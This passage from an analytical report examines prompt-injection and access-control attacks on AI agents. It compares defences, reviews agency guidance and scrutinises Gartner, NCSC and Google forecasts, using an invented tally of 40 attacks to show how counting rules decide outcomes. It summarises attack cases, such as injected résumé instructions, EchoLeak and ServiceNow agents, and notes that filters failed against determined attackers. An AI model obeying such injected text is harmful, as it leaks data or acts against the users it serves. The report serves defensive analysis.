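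Access checks and filters each catch attacks that the other misses. An access check stops the assistant from opening the payroll folder however the request is worded, even if the request results from a mistake by the model. It can't stop the assistant from following an instruction in a résumé to rate it highly, or from sending a confidential price to an approved customer, because neither requires a forbidden action. A filter might catch both by recognising the injected text, and might alert the company before the assistant acts.

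But filters are unreliable against a determined attacker. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks got past more than a dozen defences of this general kind, including one that combined two training methods and failed every time.

It makes sense to first limit the actions of an agent that can spend money or reach private data, then use filters for the attacks that remain. A summariser with no tools has fewer actions to limit, so filtering and testing matter more. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises against relying on detection alone, but accepts that fixed limits may not achieve the right balance between security and usefulness by themselves.

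### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks it lists include privilege escalation, in which an agent or attacker gains more authority than intended, and gaps in accountability. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks.

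*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* interprets the Excessive Agency entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks as a warning about agents that permanently hold more privilege than they need.

These recommendations mostly agree but differ on how ready some measures are. OpenAI tells companies to limit an agent's authority to its task now and widen it as evidence grows that the limits work. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends restricting an agent's scope, but treats permissions that change from task to task as a research question. Both support human approval for serious actions, though the Forum has more doubts about how well such approval works.

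NIST has not yet issued a standard way to identify and authorise agents. In a February paper, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a possible National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) project covering agents' identity, authorisation and audit records, along with controls against prompt injection. NCCoE summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still asking for more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for what the paper called AI.) ExecutiveGov reports that the paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so companies can't expect guidance from the project on keeping restricted documents out of a search index.

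## What do forecasts of these attacks rest on?

In a research note dated 17 October 2025, Gartner predicted that through 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit access control issues, using direct or indirect prompt injection. Mogilevsky (2025) quoted the prediction in full eleven days later in *Astrix Recognized in the 2025 Gartner Emerging Tech Impact Radar*. Gartner calls this kind of prediction a strategic planning assumption because it wants clients to base their plans on it. A company that believed this one would probably spend more on managing its agents' permissions.

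Gartner's prediction is about the share of successful attacks that fit its description, not their number. Gartner would be right if attackers succeeded only ten times by the end of 2029 and six of those attacks fit, but wrong if 4,000 out of 10,000 did, even though far more companies would have suffered the kind of attack it warned about. The share also depends on how common other attacks are, so better protection against ordinary software flaws would raise it even if the number of prompt injections stayed the same.

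### Three versions of one prediction

Gartner has since published the prediction in two other forms. One is in a press release of 26 August 2026 forecasting the size of the market for AI security products (Gartner, 2026). The other is in the description of an online briefing held on 8 October, *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (Gartner, 2026).

| Version | What the attacks will exploit | Period |
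|---|---|---|
| Research note, October 2025 | Access control issues, "using direct or indirect prompt injection as an attack vector" | Through 2029 |
| Press release, August 2026 | "access control weaknesses and prompt injections" | By 2029 |
| Briefing, October 2026 | Access control issues, "with prompt injection as a primary attack vector" | By 2029 |

In the research note, attackers use injection to exploit the access problem, so an attack counts only if it involves both. Under the briefing's wording, every counted attack must involve an access problem, but injection only has to be one of the main ways attackers get in. The "and" in the press release could mean that each attack exploits both weaknesses, or that attacks exploiting either one will together make up more than half.

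The period changes too, because "through 2029" covers every attack up to the end of that year, while "by 2029" could describe only the situation in 2029. Gartner didn't announce a revision, so these differences probably come from editing rather than new evidence. They still matter to anyone checking whether the prediction came true.

A fourth version comes from Astrix, which sells access controls for agents. Mogilevsky's post quotes the research note in full, but its opening summary mentions only that the attacks will exploit access control issues, and omits prompt injection. Mogilevsky shortened the prediction the same way in March 2026. This version is easier to fulfil because it also covers attacks that need no injection, like the one on ServiceNow's agents.

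### The NCSC's "almost certainly"

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, makes a broader judgement that organisations are increasingly connecting AI to their systems and data, and to the technology that runs physical operations, and that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit this. It lists four techniques that attackers can already use to reach wider systems through an AI system: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks.

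"Almost certainly" here is a defined term from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) Probability Yardstick, a fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the scale's seven ranges.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
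| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use the words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed the original scale in the early 2000s.

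The NCSC puts the chance that attackers will exploit connected AI at 95% or more. Gartner gives no probability for its prediction. Its "over 50%" is the share of attacks it expects to fit the description, not the chance that the prediction is right.

The NCSC can be so sure partly because a few attackers using any of the four techniques would make its claim true. The claim may already be true, given the AI-related breaches in IBM's 2026 study. The NCSC doesn't predict how many attacks will happen or what share will use injection. It lists poor identity management, which makes credentials with privileged access easier to steal, among several weaknesses that will help attackers.

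The NCSC lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. It doesn't connect this judgement to any particular evidence, and outsiders can't examine the classified part. British analysts also have a separate rating of high, moderate or low for how sound the basis of a judgement is. An analyst could think an event 90% likely from very little information. The NCSC published its judgements about AI without these ratings.

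### Forecasts of attempts and incidents

In its April 2026 post about injections on the public web, Google expected attempted indirect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication "in the near future". It gave no number or date, so almost any later increase would fit the forecast. Gartner's forecast covers successful attacks, which could fall even as attempts multiplied if models became resistant quickly enough.

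The same month, Gartner (2026) forecast that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It also expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. Gartner blames immature security practices and the growing use of MCP, which it says was built for ease of use and flexibility before security.

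These forecasts cover much more than prompt injection. Gartner's list of dangers includes vulnerable third-party components, and agents that accidentally disclose data or gain privileges while trying to be helpful. Gartner doesn't define "minor" or "major", or say where the 2025 figures came from. Two companies with identical applications could report very different numbers if one counts every blocked prompt as a minor incident and the other counts only confirmed leaks.

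The threshold of five also makes the growth from 9% to 25% look steeper. Suppose incidents happen at random, at the same average rate for every application. About 9% of applications would have five or more incidents in a year if the average were 2.35, and 25% would if it were 3.37. That share nearly triples, but the average number of incidents rises by only 43%. Real applications differ in how exposed they are, so these averages illustrate the effect and aren't estimates.

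Other Gartner forecasts are even harder to interpret. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 half of companies' security incident response work would concern custom-built AI applications, but gave no current figure for comparison. DBTA's *Predicts 2026* lists another Gartner forecast, that abuses of task-driven AI agents will cost four times as much as abuses of multi-agent systems through 2027. Like a share, this ratio doesn't show the amounts involved, so both costs could be large or both could be trivial.

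### What supports each forecast in public

Demonstrations are the most solid evidence available to these forecasters, but they show only that an attack is possible. Google expects real attackers to use indirect injection because public research has confirmed that it works. The NCSC similarly says the techniques are "already capable" of harm. But attackers can take a long time to use a technique after it has been demonstrated, and nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Demonstrations also cannot establish what share of real attacks will take a particular form, because researchers choose what to demonstrate.

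Trends in attempted attacks are more useful for forecasting. Google relies on the 32% rise in malicious injections that it found over three months. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year, although Google doesn't make that extrapolation. Nakibly and Babo's GitHub study found no such growth in attacks, and both trends cover only a short period.

Gartner's survey of security leaders, published a month before the research note, may have influenced Gartner's 2025 prediction, though the company has not said that it did. One of its analysts described prompt-based attacks at the time as "emerging and gaining traction". The survey alone could not have produced the predicted figure, because it counted organisations rather than attacks.

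Only Google explicitly bases its forecast on how attackers weigh costs against benefits. It says both are changing in attackers' favour but estimates neither.

| Forecast | Support made public | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: attackers will exploit connected AI | Techniques known to work; expert judgement drawing on named types of source | Evidence for this particular judgement; confidence rating |
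| Gartner, October 2025: over half of successful attacks on agents | Expert opinion | Method, data, definitions, probability |
| Google, April 2026: more and better attempts | Scan of the web, with its method; reasoning about costs | Counts behind the trend; cost estimates; date |
| Gartner, April 2026: applications with repeated incidents | Starting figures for 2025; expert reasoning about MCP | Source of the figures; definitions; method |

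Google's forecast is the vaguest of the four but has the best-documented support. Gartner's two forecasts are the most exact, but Gartner has not publicly explained how it derived either percentage from the evidence.

Such precision is surprising given how Gartner itself classifies the threat. The ranking it presented in June 2026 sorts threats partly by how much good information is available about them, and it places prompt injection among four that are "critical and unpredictable". An expert can still make a sensible guess from poor information, but it is hard to see why that guess should be just over half and not, say, a third.

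### How a Gartner percentage comes about

One complete report shows the kind of evidence that can support such figures. *Predicts 2022* (Olyaei, Mandy and colleagues, 2022) contains five predictions about cybersecurity leadership. Its evidence included a survey of 273 company directors, data from 770 IT organisations and a record of 838 client conversations.

One report predicted that by 2025, 60% of organisations would treat cybersecurity risk as a significant factor in choosing whom to do business with. It cited survey figures showing that 23% of security leaders monitored outside companies' security in real time, and that 56% of customers often expressed interest in the security of the companies they dealt with. Neither figure measures how many organisations choose business partners this way, and the report gives no calculation for the 60%.

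Another of the five predictions is closer to its data. Gartner predicted that by 2025 half of security leaders would have tried and failed to use statistical estimates of cyber risk to drive business decisions. In its survey, 20% of respondents already used statistical models and 43% planned to within two years, but only 36% of those who had adopted such methods had seen practical results. If everyone who planned to use the models did so and failed at the same rate, about 40% of leaders would have tried and failed (63% × 64%), which is fairly close to the predicted 50%.

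If Gartner's analysts reached the prediction about AI agents in a similar way, it reflects their judgement after surveys and many conversations with clients. People who talk to hundreds of security teams may well notice a pattern before anyone has counted it. But in 2025, when few AI agents were in use, Gartner's clients had little experience of successful attacks on them.

Gartner describes its publications as opinions that readers shouldn't take as statements of fact, both in the disclaimer that Mogilevsky reproduces under the 2025 prediction and in the 2022 report. In *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond*, Plummer, Brethenoux and colleagues also advise clients to treat predictions with longer time horizons as less likely to come true. The prediction about agents had a horizon of more than four years when it first appeared. People who repeat the percentage seldom include these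 cautions.

### Track records

The largest audit of Gartner's predictions dates from 1997, and Gartner carried it out itself. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reports that the company reviewed 400 planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. The rate was 73% for platforms and operating systems, and 68% for business applications and their development.

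Gartner's rate of 71% means little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Computerworld points out that forecasters can be right every time if they state the obvious in general terms. A fairer test would compare Gartner's rate with that of someone who assumed that current trends would continue. It would also use outside judges, since a forecaster marking its own work may be generous in doubtful cases.

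Computerworld's journalists checked several firms' predictions from the 1990s. The firms did very well on established subjects such as mainframe computers, and less well on new or fast-changing ones. Their timing was often wrong even when they had the direction right. In 1991, Gartner predicted that most leading tools for designing software would support a new style of programming by 1994, but this took until 1998. The journalists also found many predictions hard to mark right or wrong because they were cautiously worded. AI agents are a new and fast-changing subject, so the firms' record on mainframes is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about agents.

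Later reviews of Gartner's predictions are too selective to give a success rate. Tech Monitor recalls that in early 2009 Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC sales in history, then reported the strongest growth in seven years before the year ended. Tech Monitor chose this example because the forecast failed. Gartner's annual reports have a section on past predictions, which Olyaei and colleagues say deliberately features one success and one miss. The section is empty in their own report because the subject was too new. Gartner's May 2026 webinar, *Top Cybersecurity Predictions* (2026), was to include a brief look at which past predictions had come true, but its public description gives no score.

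Gartner's competitor Forrester publishes more detail about how its predictions turned out. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* describes four hits and two misses, again chosen by the company. One hit was the prediction that the satellite internet service Starlink would double its customers to 6 million, which anyone could check against Starlink's announcements. Another was that three-quarters of companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester counted this as correct because a report had found that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and it estimated that agent projects were in "the same ballpark". But the report covered a different and much larger group of projects. A prediction about attacks on agents could be judged just as leniently in 2029.

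Gartner told Tech Monitor that its research goes through rigorous peer review. Forrester analyst Renee Murphy said her firm checks the previous year's predictions every year, but that analysts are "pretty much left alone" when they make a prediction. One IT director said he would happily subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong.

### Who repeats the prediction

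Companies that sell security products have done much to spread Gartner's prediction. Palo Alto Networks' web page *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* offers the research note and displays the prediction in large type above an advertisement for the company's own AI security platform. The page also displays the note's prediction that more than 60% of companies will use such a platform by 2030, up from less than 10% in 2025. The security company HackerOne also distributes the note, through its *Gartner Emerging Tech Impact Radar*. Astrix, which Gartner named as a sample vendor, calls the access control problem in the prediction "the precise problem we solve".

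Gartner's August press release forecast that spending on securing AI would rise by 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion, and cited the attacks it predicts as one reason for companies to buy specialised tools. Gartner sells research and advice to both buyers and suppliers of technology, and both have more reason to pay for these when the market is growing.

None of this shows that the prediction is wrong. Gartner states that outside parties have no influence on its research and that it doesn't endorse the vendors it names. Commercial interests probably affect which predictions people hear more than what the predictions say. A company that sells access controls has more reason to circulate a forecast that blames access control than one that blames something else. Repetition of the same figure on several companies' websites isn't further evidence for it, because all the copies come from the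 same analysts.

### Is indirect injection hard to automate?

At a conference in June 2026, one of Gartner's own analysts, Dennis Xu, gave a reason to expect fewer attacks. He said indirect injection of agents is "hard to automate" because somebody has to plant the malicious website or email by hand, according to Gartner's summary (2026). But Google had argued two months earlier that attackers were starting to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers the cost of each attack.

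For attacks aimed at large numbers of people, Google has the better argument. Criminals automated email long before language models existed, and they can send injections the same way. Google also found a web page with an injection that was meant to promote a business and seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found came from a few templates, which also shows how easily people copy such text.

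Xu's point applies better to an attack on one company's agent. The attacker has to find out what the agent reads and which tools it has, as some of the attackers on GitHub evidently did, and then put the text where the agent will read it. OpenAI's GPT-Red finds successful injections automatically, but OpenAI tells it when it has succeeded, and an outsider often can't see whether an attack on a private system worked. Xu may also have been comparing indirect injection with direct injection, which a program can attempt thousands of times through an ordinary chat window.

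In May 2025 the NCSC judged it unlikely (about a 25% to 35% chance on its scale) that anyone would fully automate advanced cyberattacks by 2027. The NCSC was almost certain that skilled attackers would keep trying to automate parts of the process. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the first judgement now looks cautious. An attacker needs only partial automation to plant text in an email or a web page anyway.

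Google's economic argument has a gap of its own. An attack is worth attempting if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Google argues that *V* is rising because agents can do more, and that *c* is falling because of automation. But *p* is changing as well. It depends on whether the model follows the injected instruction and on whether the agent then manages to carry it out. More capable agents are better at carrying instructions out, which helps the attacker, but training has made the best models much less likely to follow them.

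If the 18-fold improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests held everywhere, an attack would remain equally attractive only if its ratio of value to cost also rose 18-fold. Gray Swan's results imply a 3.5-fold improvement, which cheaper attacks and more valuable targets could more easily offset. Google's forecast of more attempts is therefore plausible, but successful attacks may not increase at the same rate.

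Xu's remark also matters for Gartner's prediction about shares. If injection remains laborious while AI makes it easy to search for missing identity checks, attacks without injection will grow faster than attacks with it. That would make the version in the 2025 research note less likely to come true and Astrix's shortened version more likely. Xu co-hosted the October briefing whose description repeated the prediction, so he presumably sees no conflict between it and his remark. Both could be right, because a type of attack can be rare and still make up most of a small total.

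### Forty invented attacks

Suppose that by the end of 2029 investigators have complete records of 40 successful attacks on AI agents. The numbers are invented, but the disclosed cases include an example of most kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that used excess permissions | Tenable's booking agent, which could read every customer's record | 14 |
| Injection within proper permissions | EchoLeak, which sought data the user was entitled to read | 8 |
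| Access flaw without injection | ServiceNow, which didn't verify who was asking | 10 |
| Neither | A malicious software component that the agent's developer installed | 8 |

Whether Gartner's prediction is true of these attacks depends on how one counts them.

| Counting rule | Attacks that count | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and excess permissions are both required | 14 | 35% | No |
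| Every injection counts as an access failure | 14 + 8 = 22 | 55% | Yes |
| Any access flaw counts, with or without injection | 14 + 10 = 24 | 60% | Yes |
| Either cause counts | 14 + 8 + 10 = 32 | 80% | Yes |

The wording of the 2025 note fits either of the top two rows. A strict reader would say that EchoLeak exploited no access control issue, because Copilot respected its user's permissions, and would arrive at 35%. Another reader would call any successful injection an access failure, because a stranger used someone else's authority, and would arrive at 55%. The confused deputy tradition supports the second reading, but that reading makes the words "access control issues" redundant, because every successful injection would qualify.

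The briefing's version of the forecast comes true because 60% of the attacks count towards it, with injection as the route in 14 of those 24. Astrix's version also comes true at 60%. The result for the press release's version depends on what "and" means. It is false if an attack must meet both conditions, since 35% do, and true if either condition is enough, since 80% meet at least one.

These results assume that investigators know about every attack, which is unlikely. An injection within proper permissions leaves ordinary-looking log entries, so it is probably the kind most often missed. If investigators found only two of those eight attacks, the total would fall to 34. The share with any access flaw would rise from 60% to 71%, and the share with any injection would drop from 55% to 47%. The same attacks would then make the prediction fail under a rule that it passed with complete records.

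These shares also depend on what counts as one attack. Suppose that one of the eight injections within proper permissions was a single email that worked on the assistants of 100 companies. Counting each victim separately would give 139 attacks, with injection involved in 87% of them and an access flaw in only 17%. Since many companies use the same few models and products, widespread attacks of this kind could easily make up most of the real total.

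Even with clear rules, 40 cases would be too few to settle a close result. If they were a random sample from a larger set of attacks, a share of 55% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take nearly 400 cases, far more than the number of publicly documented attacks on AI agents.

### What a checkable version would specify

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require intelligence analysts to make judgements that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a period of time. Analysts must also separate what they know from what they assume, and keep a fully referenced version for audit. Gartner's prediction has a hypothesis and a period but no probability. The NCSC's judgement has all three, but its hypothesis is so broad that evidence could hardly prove it wrong.

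A checkable version of Gartner's prediction would have to settle several matters in advance:

- **The attacks.** It would define an AI agent and a successful attack, and say whether researchers' demonstrations count. One campaign against many companies would count either once or once per victim.
- **The access problem.** A workable test is whether the attack would have failed if the agent had held only the permissions its task needed and the software had checked who was asking. EchoLeak would not count under this test, and ServiceNow would.
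- **The link with injection.** The forecaster would state whether every counted attack must involve injection, and report direct and indirect injection separately.
- **The records.** It would name the source of the cases before the period began, and say how to treat attacks whose cause nobody established, such as the Cline release.
- **The period and the probability.** It would give a start date, an end date and the forecaster's chance of being right.

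One possible forecast is "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, more than half of the successful attacks on AI agents in a named incident database will have involved both an injected instruction and a permission that the task didn't need. Probability: 60%." The forecaster could publish the reasoning for the 50% threshold and the 60% probability, and say what evidence in 2027 or 2028 would change them. Someone else could then score the forecast without guessing what its author meant.

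The incident database is the hardest part to supply. Neither the CVE list nor IBM's yearly study counts attacks on agents. To apply the rules above, investigators would need to know what each agent had permission to do, what its task required and which text prompted its actions. Victims rarely publish such records, and many applications don't keep them.
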